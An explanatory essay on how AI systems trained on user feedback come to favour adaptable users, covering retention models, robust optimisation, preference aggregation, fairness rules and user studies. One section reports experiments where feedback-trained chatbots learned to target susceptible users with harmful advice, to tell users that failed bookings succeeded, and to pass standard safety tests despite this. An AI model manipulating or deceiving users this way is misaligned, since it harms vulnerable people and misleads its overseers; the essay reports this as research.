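An AI can learn about a disabled user's needs from what they say or what they do. The best reason to ask is that some needs become visible only after harm. Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and a system that relied on behaviour would have to cause a seizure to discover this. Pain and fatigue are also hard to observe. Someone might manage small buttons well for ten minutes and be in pain or exhausted that evening.

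Declaring needs takes effort, especially when users must do it separately for every service. If somebody uses 30 services and each takes five minutes to set up, they spend two and a half hours, and they may have to do it again with a new device. The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure, a project that Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues describe, aims to avoid this by storing a person's preferences online or on a portable token, so that each device they use configures itself to match.

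A shared profile saves time, but every service that reads it could learn something about the person's health. Storing a setting such as "large text" instead of a diagnosis can reduce this risk, though an unusual combination of settings may still reveal the diagnosis. Disclosure can also lead to worse service, as it did for users whose biographies made them seem less educated. Users of the speech models that did worse after receiving a diagnosis would likewise have given up some privacy and got less accurate transcripts. Moure and colleagues argue that clinical information should be optional and under the user's control.

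Inference works best when people can't say what they need, don't think of themselves as disabled, or have abilities that vary from hour to hour. It can also work without a diagnostic label. SUPPLE gave people with muscular dystrophy small, closely spaced buttons for their slow, short movements, and people with cerebral palsy large, widely spaced ones for their fast but less accurate movements. The program had no information about either condition. A single layout for "motor impairment" would have failed at least one of these groups.

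It is dangerous for a system to infer the disability itself. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 users have a motor impairment that makes them miss buttons, and a detector correctly flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 people, who might be missing buttons because they are on a bus or holding a baby. Only 18 of the 67 people flagged have the impairment, so the label is wrong nearly three times out of four. If the company stores those labels, it creates health records that are mostly false and that nobody agreed to.

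If the system only makes the buttons larger, the same detector does much less harm. The 49 people on buses or holding babies probably want larger buttons too, and anyone who doesn't can change them back. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a user is unable or unwilling to adapt, but this matters little when the same adjustment helps in either case. It matters more when a mistake is harmful, for example if an assistant starts using simpler language with someone who merely speaks slowly.

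An AI can also infer when to ask. One early system that Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues review monitored people's typing, detected problems such as pressing two keys at once, and recommended new keyboard settings. Users did not have to know that the settings existed, but they still decided whether to change them.

In the UN committee's view, an organisation can have a duty to accommodate someone who hasn't asked, if it should have realised that they might need help, but it must then discuss the change with them. A voice assistant that keeps cutting somebody off could do this by asking, "Would you like more time to finish speaking?" The person can accept without saying whether they stutter, and the assistant could save the answer so they don't have to repeat it.

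## How training on user feedback comes to favour adaptable users

When someone gives up on a voice assistant that can't understand them, its logs stop including their speech. If the company trains the next version on those logs, that version learns from the people the assistant already suits. A feedback-trained system is one whose developers adjust its behaviour using the ratings, choices or continued use of its users. Such a system can come to favour flexible users without anyone intending it, through a loop with four steps:

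1. People who adapt to the system get better results.
2. People who get better results are more likely to keep using it.
3. People who keep using it supply more data and feedback.
4. Developers train the next version on that data, so it suits those people even better.

People who don't adapt get worse results, then leave or stay silent, and so have less influence on the next version.

### The evidence for each step

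Researchers have measured the first step in at least one setting. In the image-copying experiment, better prompts accounted for about half of the gain from a new model. The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic (2026) analysed a week of conversations with its Claude models and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 after also accounting for differences such as country and choice of model.

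These people may have learned to use Claude better. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and Anthropic points out that people who signed up and then left are missing from the data. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If the less successful users leave faster, until they make up only a quarter of long-standing users, the average among long-standing users is 75%, which is also a gap of 5 points, even though nobody has learned anything.

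The evidence for the second step is what people say they would do. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) asked people who had tried an autocomplete system whether they would continue to use it. A change that made one group more satisfied also made that group more willing to continue. It is plausible that people actually leave when a system serves them badly, but this is an inference from their answers.

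Part of the third step follows directly, because someone who has left produces no data. Ratings are more complicated because few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 users of a chat tool for software developers, who rated about 200 of its 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A few people can therefore strongly influence the ratings, but the claim that they are the more adaptable users is an inference.

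Laboratory studies support the fourth step by showing that a model's behaviour depends on the mix of data or ratings used to train it. None of these studies tracks all four steps in a working service or sorts users by adaptability, so the whole loop is still inferred from its parts.

### A model of who stays

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the second and third steps with a retention model. In each round, the expected number of users in group k is

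λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in the current round and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Rₖ is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves it, and ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

Suppose each of two groups gains 100 newcomers per round. The first group loses 10% of its existing users each round, and the second loses 30%.

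| Round | First group | Second group | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| **1** | 190 | 170 | 47% |
| **5** | 469 | 294 | 39% |
| **10** | 686 | 327 | 32% |
| **Eventually** | 1,000 | 333 | 25% |

A group stops growing when as many people leave as arrive. For the first group, that happens at 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 users, and for the second at 100 / 0.3 = 333. The second group's share falls from half to a quarter even though both groups are equally interested in joining.

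At the start, 20% of all users leave in each round. Eventually only 15% do, because most of those who remain belong to the group that the service suits. The company may think the drop means that its service is improving.

The model assumes that badly served people can leave, but a disabled person who has no other way to use a computer may stay however poor the service is. Their data would stay too, which would weaken the loop, but they would still bear the burden.

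### How a better average can mean worse service

The table keeps the leaving rates fixed, but retraining can change them. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss over the data they have, so a group with less data has less influence on the model.

Suppose a voice assistant must wait through a certain length of silence before treating a sentence as finished. One second suits fast speakers and three seconds suits slow speakers, who pause more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the assistant's wait and the wait that suits them. The average loss is then lowest when the assistant's wait equals the average of the waits that suit its users.

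| Slow speakers' share | Wait chosen | Fast speakers' loss | Slow speakers' loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **25%** | 1.5 seconds | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

When the slow speakers' share falls to a quarter, the average loss drops but their own loss more than doubles. More of them leave, and the next version waits even less time. Slow speakers who can learn to fill their pauses may be able to keep using the assistant, but those who can't are more likely to leave.

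Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a mathematically equivalent example in which the fraction of a group that stays is e^(−loss). They show that equal treatment is unstable, because any small imbalance between the groups grows until the system suits only one of them. They also simulate a classifier that starts out equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, and after 500 rounds of retraining that group had almost disappeared.

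This instability occurs only if reducing one group's loss raises the other's by a large enough amount. An assistant that could learn to wait one second for some people and three for others would avoid this conflict, provided it had enough data from both groups.

Rigid users can lose out even if nobody leaves. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) study models whose decisions change how people behave. In one example, a system accepts people who score above a cut-off. People are qualified if their original score is at least 0.5. Seventy per cent of people can put a lot of effort into raising their scores, while the rest can barely change theirs.

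As the adaptable group's scores rise, the system raises its cut-off to stay accurate, eventually to 0.625. By then it classifies everyone in that group correctly, but only 88% of the less adaptable group. All its mistakes are rejections of qualified people who can't make the effort that the higher cut-off requires. They make up nearly a quarter of the qualified people in the less adaptable group.

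### Protecting a group without labels

Developers often don't know which users belong to which group, so they can't check each group's loss directly. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well even if the mix of users is less favourable than in the data.

The developers first choose the smallest group they want to protect, as a share a of all users. Instead of minimising the average loss over the data P, they minimise the worst average loss over every reweighted version Q of the data that satisfies

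D(Q, P) ≤ (1/a − 1)²,

where D is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how much the reweighting changes the data. This limit is wide enough to include the case in which any one group of at least that size makes up all the data. The worst average is therefore at least as high as any such group's own loss, so pushing it down limits how badly the model can serve each of them.

In practice, training ignores every loss below a threshold, η, and minimises the average square of the amount by which the other losses exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a quarter of the assistant's users are slow speakers. The best wait rises from 1.5 seconds to about 1.98. This protects the slow speakers, whose loss falls from 2.25 to 1.05, but the loss for the fast-speaking majority rises from 0.25 to 0.95, and the average loss rises from 0.75 to 0.98.

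Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on autocomplete systems that learned from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They trained systems on five mixes of the dialects, with and without DRO. They had people retype ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one of the systems, and collected 1,000 responses.

With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the median satisfaction of people typing in the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. In the retention model, cutting the leaving rate from 30% to 15% would double a group's stable size from 333 to 667.

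The experiment is good evidence that a different training objective can improve a system for a minority. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because the researchers used people's answers to simulate how user numbers would change. They also assigned the tweets, so the people typing them did not necessarily speak the dialect. Everyone had to copy the tweets, so nobody could adapt by choosing words the system predicted better. The results therefore apply to users who keep to their own way of writing, and the experiment did not measure how many would do so in practice.

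### When the remedies fail

Distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to people with high losses, whatever the cause of those losses. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit bad data that appears to come from a badly served minority. They also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. No reweighting can help a group that has disappeared from the data.

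Another problem is that users respond to the remedy. Jin and colleagues give an example that translates easily to the voice assistant. Suppose 40% of users are slow speakers, and the developers give extra weight to whichever group the last version served worse. Slow speakers now count for 60% of the training data, so the wait becomes 2.2 seconds. This attracts slow speakers and puts off fast ones, until slow speakers make up 60% of users. The developers then give the extra weight to fast speakers, the wait drops to 1.8 seconds, and the shares reverse again, so the assistant keeps alternating between the two settings.

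The trouble comes from setting the weights by the previous version's losses, although Jin and colleagues present it as a failure of DRO. A full solution would involve finding the best wait and the worst weights together. In this example, the wait would then settle at 2 seconds, which gives both groups the same loss. The example is therefore better evidence against a common shortcut than against DRO itself, although Jin and colleagues are right that Hashimoto and colleagues' method has no general guarantee of settling.

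One of their own methods changes the weights more gently. It multiplies each group's share by 1 + ρ × its previous loss, where ρ is the strength of the correction, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With ρ = 1 and the losses from the 1.5-second wait, the slow speakers' weight rises from 25% to 46%, and the next wait is 1.93 seconds. This method needs group labels, but another of their methods adds a penalty for the square of each person's loss and works without labels.

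Jin and colleagues prove that their methods converge if users respond mildly enough to each new version and the loss has a suitably simple shape, which it generally doesn't for neural networks. In a test with a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits, the methods still reduced unfairness, but some runs were unstable.

### Who leaves ratings

Ratings might partly offset the loop, because unhappy people may be more likely to give them. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 conversations go well. If people rate 1% of the good conversations and 5% of the bad ones, the company receives 80 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. Only about 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the conversations went well.

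The company can't correct this from the ratings alone. It would get the same 80 good ratings and 100 bad ones if only 44% of conversations went well and people were equally likely to rate good and bad conversations.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a deployed system, which appeared to be 34% satisfactory from its raw ratings and 83% after correction. The figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication (a technical description that inventors release to stop others from patenting an idea). The two works share an author, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the earlier one had no public, reproducible test. Since the 83% is a corrected estimate, the figures are weak evidence of how biased real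 ratings are.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their methods on 10,232 AI responses that GPT-4 had graded, 62% of them as good. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when a response was bad as when it was good. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26% for the share of good responses. Their best method gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

That method relies on an assumption about how often satisfied and dissatisfied people leave ratings. Versions without a good assumption missed by 22 to 33 points. The assumption can also make the estimate less accurate than the raw ratings. When the simulated users rated good and bad responses equally often, the raw ratings were off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate was off by 12.5.

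Correcting an average also does not necessarily protect a minority of users. The method groups conversations by topic, not by how well the system suits each user, and gives complaints less influence on the overall estimate. That makes sense if complainers are overrepresented, but it could also hide a small group with a persistent problem. The method also cannot account for people who have stopped using the system, because they have no conversations to reweight.

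Some dissatisfied users do not use the rating buttons either. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave people scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. When the problem seemed serious, such as a potentially harmful response, some skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), even experienced users of conversational AI described barriers to giving good feedback.

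### What users notice that model judges miss

A company may not be able to replace missing user feedback by having a language model judge its answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints and corrections from real conversations and had two models revise the original answers, with and without seeing what the user had said. Seeing the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

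The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. A strong model judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to favour better style over better content.

The figures from real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers. The check was much more reliable on answers with errors that the researchers had inserted. On those answers too, feedback helped both models, and the judge often missed the larger model's corrections.

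On the answers with inserted errors, saying only that something was wrong raised the share of problems fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points, while explaining how to fix it raised the share by 9 to 32 points. A user who can explain what went wrong may therefore have more influence than one who only clicks a button, even if both give feedback equally often.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback that seemed to reflect one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. This is reasonable when training a model for everyone. But a company using a similar filter could discard requests that matter to a minority, such as a slow speaker's request for more time.

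### How averaging preferences can erase a minority

Even if everyone gives feedback, the way developers combine it can leave some people with no influence. Developers usually train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, then train the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose 90 raters like short instructions and ten need every step spelled out. They score three possible answers from 0 to 1.

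| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| **Every step spelled out** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| **Short, with the steps below** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 |

An assistant trained to maximise the average gives the short answer every time, so the ten raters never get the answer they prefer, even though they make up a tenth of the group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with preferences that differ in this way.

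Its remedy is to maximise the worst-off group's score, which in the table means choosing the third answer. This requires a separate reward model for each group. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that sort raters by demographics or by patterns in their preferences. It also warns that training can narrow an assistant's behaviour even when the reward supports a wider range of answers.

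Another approach is to show the disagreement in the predicted scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes reward models that predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. For the short answer, such a model could show that most people would give it 1 and a few would give it 0, while an ordinary model would show only 0.90.

Newer work also considers whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that maximising average benefit can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget is large enough to meet everyone's. Suppose a company can afford 100 ratings. Each rating from the majority improves the service for the majority by 2 points, and each rating from the minority improves it for the minority by 1. The majority needs an improvement of 100 points and the minority needs 40. Maximising the total benefit means collecting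 all 100 ratings from the majority, which leaves the minority with no improvement. Collecting 60 from the majority and 40 from the minority would meet both needs.

The paper proposes giving each group a welfare weight and shows that suitable weights can produce an allocation that meets the priority group's needs. Somebody still has to decide which groups get priority. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats protecting the worst-off as one of several possible rules, each expressing a different view of what matters. A group whose members never give ratings won't have a reward model of its own, so training can't protect it as the worst-off group.

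### When a model learns whom it can influence

A system that learns from flexible users can serve them badly, because people can give high ratings to something that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy-style chatbot about problems such as substance abuse. Most rated sound advice highly, but some were susceptible, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour.

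Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, a model trained on user feedback learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating the vast majority of users appropriately. Susceptibility differs from adaptability, since someone may readily rephrase a request to suit a chatbot and still be hard to talk into a bad decision. But both can make a person's feedback more rewarding to the system, and training on ratings doesn't distinguish users the system has helped from users it has manipulated.

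Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved test scores, which could give developers false confidence.

Using another model to filter out harmful training examples worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lie, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking.

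Williams and colleagues used no real users, and their models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, are small and old by current standards. Their experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in deployed systems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Those models generally had no information about individual raters, so the study is stronger evidence for a general risk of deception than for the targeting of particular people.

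Later work suggests that the problem would be hard to detect. The model judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested often missed faults in content, which is a reason not to rely on one to filter out subtle manipulation. User ratings would not establish how common such manipulation is either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using AI may disempower people, notes that users choose whether to rate Claude's answers, so the ratings may overrepresent very good and very bad conversations. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of users it was trained on.

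## Rules for treating rigid and flexible partners fairly

An AI that serves several people can't always give each of them their own way, so it needs a rule for deciding who should adapt. Suppose Ana and Ben share a household assistant that orders their dinner, and on ten evenings they want different dishes. Each evening, the assistant proposes one person's dish. If both approve, it places the order, and the person who chose the dish gets a payoff of 3 while the other gets 1. If either refuses, both get nothing. Ben approves anything, but Ana has only ever approved her own choice.

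If the assistant always proposes Ana's dish, she gets 30 and Ben gets 10. If it alternates and Ana never gives way, five evenings end in stalemate and they get 15 and 5, which is worse for both. But if the assistant starts by proposing Ben's dish and Ana agrees to take turns after two stalemates, Ana and Ben each get their own choice on four of the remaining eight evenings, for a payoff of 16 each.

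The right choice therefore depends on whether Ana can change. She may just prefer her own dish, or she may be allergic to Ben's. The table shows what five rules recommend in each case, with Ana's payoff first. We assume that the assistant knows which case applies and that, if Ana can give way, doing so is as hard for her as it is for Ben.

| Rule | Ana can change | Ana cannot change |
|---|---|---|
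| **Highest total** | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
| **Equal results** | 16, 16 | 0, 0 |
| **Equal adaptation burden** | 16, 16 | 0, 0 |
| **Best result for the worst-off** | 16, 16 | 30, 10 |
| **Reciprocity** | 16, 16 | 0, 0 |

If Ana has allergies, applying any of three of the five rules strictly would leave both partners without dinner on all ten evenings. Each of those three rules needs an exception for people who cannot change.

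### The case for each rule

Maximising the total avoids wasting any benefit. Every dinner is worth 4 points to the pair, whoever chose it, so two stalemates meant to teach Ana a lesson lose 8 points. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026) found a similar loss in simulations of nudging people who differ in how receptive they are. Spreading the effort more equally among them reduced overall adoption. But under this rule it doesn't matter who gets the benefit, so 20 points each is no better than 30 and 10. The rule also gives Ben a reason to start refusing, as Ana does.

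Equal results are most attractive when people start from unequal positions. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) gives the example of ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that phones mothers with health information and gives priority to those who engage less at first, often from marginalised communities. Dividing the calls proportionally would not close the gap between groups. But exact equality can do harm. If Ana can't change, every dinner gives her 2 more points than it gives Ben, so the only way to make them equal is to order nothing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

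Compensation can avoid it. Ana could pay more of the bill or let Ben choose the film. If this moved 10 points from her to him, both would have 20, which is better for Ben than any outcome in the table. A full transfer may still be too much to expect of Ana, whose allergies already make her life harder.

The best reason to equalise burdens rather than results is that results leave out the effort of adapting. Suppose Ana can eat Ben's dishes, but a digestive condition makes giving way four times as hard for her as for him. Their burdens are equal if Ben gives way eight times and Ana twice. She then gets 26 and he gets 14, before subtracting the effort. If she can't give way at all, their burdens are equal only when neither adapts, so they get no dinner. The assistant could solve this by doing the work of finding a restaurant that serves both dishes.

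John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society's basic institutions should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. A similar rule for dinner never makes Ana worse off unless Ben gains. Ben gets 16 points instead of 10 if Ana can change, but if she can't, 10 is the most he can get without compensation. The main objection is that the rule ignores how much others lose. Here, Ana loses 14 points so that Ben can gain 6. It is also unclear who is worse off, since Ana may have the harder life even if she does better at dinner.

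Reciprocity means proposing each person's dish only as often as they approve the other person's. Like conditional yielding in the game of chicken, it protects Ben if Ana refuses only because refusing works, but it punishes Ana if she can't change.

When Ana can't change, following her and compensating Ben is better than any of the strict rules. When she can change, taking turns is best under four of the five rules, and giving in to her is best only under the rule that picks the highest total.

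### Measuring who bears the burden

To equalise burdens, a designer has to measure them. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, offer a measure for institutions that accept everyone who reaches a threshold, such as lenders that use credit scores. The social burden of a decision rule f is

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ].

Here x is what a person is like now, x′ is any changed version of them that f would accept, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing from x to x′. The condition y = 1 restricts the average to qualified people, which for a lender means those who would repay. The social burden is the average minimum cost for qualified people to be accepted, including those who give up because they find the cost too high. The social gap is the difference in burden between two groups.

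The same measure could apply to an AI assistant. The score would reflect how closely a person's requests fit the form the assistant handles well, and anyone with a legitimate request would count as qualified.

Suppose that in each of two groups, a third of the qualified people start with a score of 50, a third with 60 and a third with 70. Raising a score by one point costs 1 in the first group and 3 in the second.

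| Threshold | First group's burden | Second group's burden | Social gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **60** | 3.3 | 10 | 6.7 |
| **70** | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **80** | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Although the groups are equally qualified and have the same scores, a higher threshold widens the gap between their burdens of adapting. Milli and colleagues prove that if adapting is κ times as burdensome for one group as for the other, this gap is κ − 1 times the smaller burden. When κ is 3, the gap is always twice the smaller burden, so it can never shrink as the threshold rises.

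Institutions have a reason to raise the threshold, because some unqualified people also learn to improve their scores. Under fairly general assumptions, any threshold that is more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody adapted also imposes a greater social burden. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should weigh accuracy against this burden.

The researchers also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the score needed for a loan therefore widened the gap in burden between the groups, even when gaining a point was equally hard for both. The researchers had to assume how hard it is to gain a point, so the data show which group bears more of the burden but not how large the burden is.

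The measure works poorly for people who cannot adapt. If even one qualified person can't reach the threshold no matter what they do, their cost is infinite, and so is their group's average. A developer would have to count such people separately, because leaving them out would make the system look fairer than it is.

### When help leads to a higher standard

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that making it easier to adapt for the people who find it hardest, for example with free lessons, can leave everyone except the decision-maker worse off.

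In one model, a decision-maker publishes a cut-off score, and people raise their own scores if acceptance, which is worth 1 to them, is worth more than what they give up to do so. Raising a score doesn't make anyone better qualified. One group has to give up more than the other to raise its scores, and the decision-maker has to use the same cut-off for both.

In one example, people in the low-cost group are qualified if their original score is at least 0.4, and people in the high-cost group if theirs is at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets the cut-off at 0.398. This accepts exactly the qualified people from the high-cost group, but also some unqualified people from the low-cost group.

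The decision-maker then offers to pay about 44% of the high-cost group's costs. Because that group can now reach a higher score, the decision-maker raises the cut-off to 0.546, which keeps out the unqualified people in the low-cost group. Someone in the high-cost group with an original score of 0.35 would have paid 0.47 to reach the old cut-off, but must pay 0.99 to reach the new one, even after the subsidy. Qualified people in that group with scores between 0.3 and 0.348 no longer get in, and the low-cost group has to meet the higher standard without a subsidy.

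The subsidy fails because the higher cut-off adds more to people's costs than the subsidy removes. If the cut-off had stayed at 0.398, the same subsidy would have reduced that person's cost to 0.26. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the standard fixed when offering help. They prove that the harm can happen, but not that it is common. A company could easily repeat the mistake by offering lessons in how to word requests and then deciding that its assistant no longer needs to understand people who word them badly.

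### Whether people should bear the cost of their own rigidity

Most people would treat Ana's allergy differently from a preference. Luck egalitarian philosophers explain this by saying that inequalities are unfair when they result from bad luck but can be fair when they result from choices people are responsible for. On this view, Ben should accommodate Ana's allergy but need not accommodate a habit she could drop.

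Many cases fall in between. Suppose Ana grew up with one kind of food and finds everything else unpleasant. In the first part of *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin imagines a man, Louis, who deliberately develops a taste for luxuries and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thinks making others pay for this would be unfair. In his view, people should generally pay for tastes they are glad to have, while society should compensate them for disabilities and for cravings they wish they didn't have.

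G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that the important question is whether people could have avoided the taste. One of his examples is a man who hates fishing, which is cheap, and loves photography, which he can't afford. If he couldn't have helped forming this taste and can't get rid of it, Cohen sees his disadvantage as bad luck that deserves compensation. On Dworkin's view, Ana should bear the burden of her taste if she is happy with it. Cohen would be more sympathetic, because she did not choose how she grew up.

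Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), objects that the whole approach is too harsh on people who make bad choices, since it seems to justify leaving an uninsured driver to die after a crash he caused. She also objects that it insults the people it helps by treating them as objects of pity, and that it requires officials to make intrusive judgements about who is to blame. She argues that equality should instead mean ensuring that everyone has what they need to take part in society as an equal.

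Her objection applies strongly to an AI that sorts people into those who can't adapt and those who won't. An assistant that demanded proof of an allergy before it stopped proposing Ben's dishes would be intrusive, and it still couldn't judge whether Ana was responsible for her tastes. But if it never distinguished between reasons for refusing, it would reward anyone who refused often enough.

The assistant could combine the two views by guaranteeing everyone a basic level of service, whatever their reasons for not adapting, and applying reciprocity only to anything beyond that. For example, Ana would always get a dinner she is willing to eat, but she and Ben would take turns choosing dessert. This limits both the harm if the assistant misjudges Ana and the reward for refusing to adapt.

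### When a flexible partner seems content

Ben may say he is happy to eat whatever Ana wants, but people can learn to want only what they expect to get. If the assistant takes his statement at face value, it has no reason to change anything.

Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this unconscious process from deliberately learning to like what is available. If Ben has asked for his own dish many times without success, he may have stopped wanting it without noticing.

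Martha Nussbaum gives a more serious example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a woman who worked at a brick kiln in India, did heavier work than the men for lower pay and had no chance of promotion. She accepted this as the way things were and did not protest. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor test of justice, and that it is better to ask what people are able to do and be.

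A flexible partner's good ratings may reflect low expectations. Training an AI on user feedback makes this worse, because the AI can learn that always siding with the rigid partner delights one user and draws no complaints.

The assistant could also be paternalistic. Ben may really not care about food, and an assistant that insisted he must be unhappy would be ignoring what he says. A better approach could be to offer him his own choice for a week and then ask which arrangement he prefers. If he still says he doesn't mind, his answer is better evidence of what he wants than it was when he had never had a choice.

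### How people react to unequal help

Researchers have tested how people respond to some of these rules when a machine divides help among teammates. These experiments varied people's skill or share of the help, not their adaptability, so they provide only indirect evidence about rigid and flexible partners.

In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) paired people online to play a shared game of Tetris. On each of 30 turns, an algorithm decided which player would place the next seven blocks. It estimated each player's skill from their past scores and favoured the better one, but guaranteed each player a minimum share of the turns, which was 25%, 33% or 50% depending on the game.

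The researchers analysed data from 282 people. Weaker players trusted the system more with a minimum of 33% than with 25% (p = 0.037). The difference between 50% and 25% was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The overall test is weaker than reported, because its statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, not the printed 0.025. Weaker players' ratings of fairness did not differ significantly across the three versions, perhaps because some accepted that the better player should have more turns. One participant wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

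The researchers expected higher minimums to lower the team's score, but found no significant difference. Weaker players seemed to do worse per turn when they had fewer turns, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of favouring the stronger player. The study therefore gives some support to a guaranteed minimum share, though it could have missed a small loss in performance.

In a later experiment with 232 people, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a clearer conflict between fairness and the total. *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* again used Tetris, but in some pairs one player, chosen at random, got 90% of the blocks. The player left with 10% rated the division 2.81 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 3.66 when both had equal shares. That player also felt more distant from their partner, who had not caused the imbalance.

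Pairs with unequal shares of the blocks averaged 896 points, and pairs with equal shares averaged 548. The researchers suggest that players with equal shares may have followed conflicting strategies, like a person and a robot pushing a table in opposite directions. The advantage of unequal shares is uncertain for pairs who believed that an AI was dividing the blocks. Their estimated difference was 194 points with a standard error of 175, so it could easily be chance, although the paper's table marks it as highly significant.

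Favouring one person may also change how teammates treat each other. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) summarises several of these experiments and reports that people who get more from a machine may feel empowered over their teammates. Unfair sharing could also cause tension in groups building a tower together.

Some people object to unfair help even when they benefit from it. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), 40 people competed against a robot at Space Invaders, a shooting game, while a second robot helped one side or the other. People rated the helper's fairness at 3.48 out of 5 when it helped both sides equally, and at about 1.6 when it favoured one side for half the game. They also trusted its morals less when it favoured one side. The people it favoured rated it only slightly fairer than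 those it neglected did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.07). With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People may also feel less guilty about beating a robot than a person.

*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gave 929 people scenarios in which an AI divided something among them and others. The strongest single predictor of how fair and trustworthy they judged the AI to be was whether the outcome favoured them. If a company asks its users whether its assistant is fair, their answers may therefore mainly reflect whether they are getting what they want.

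Rules that look fair to a designer can also annoy the people they apply to. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) built a simulated robot that assigned cookie-decorating jobs to balance how much each teammate's abilities and preferences counted. The researchers' measure predicted a perfect fairness rating of 7, but the six people who tried the robot gave it an average of 3.33. The most capable wanted more of the work they were best at.

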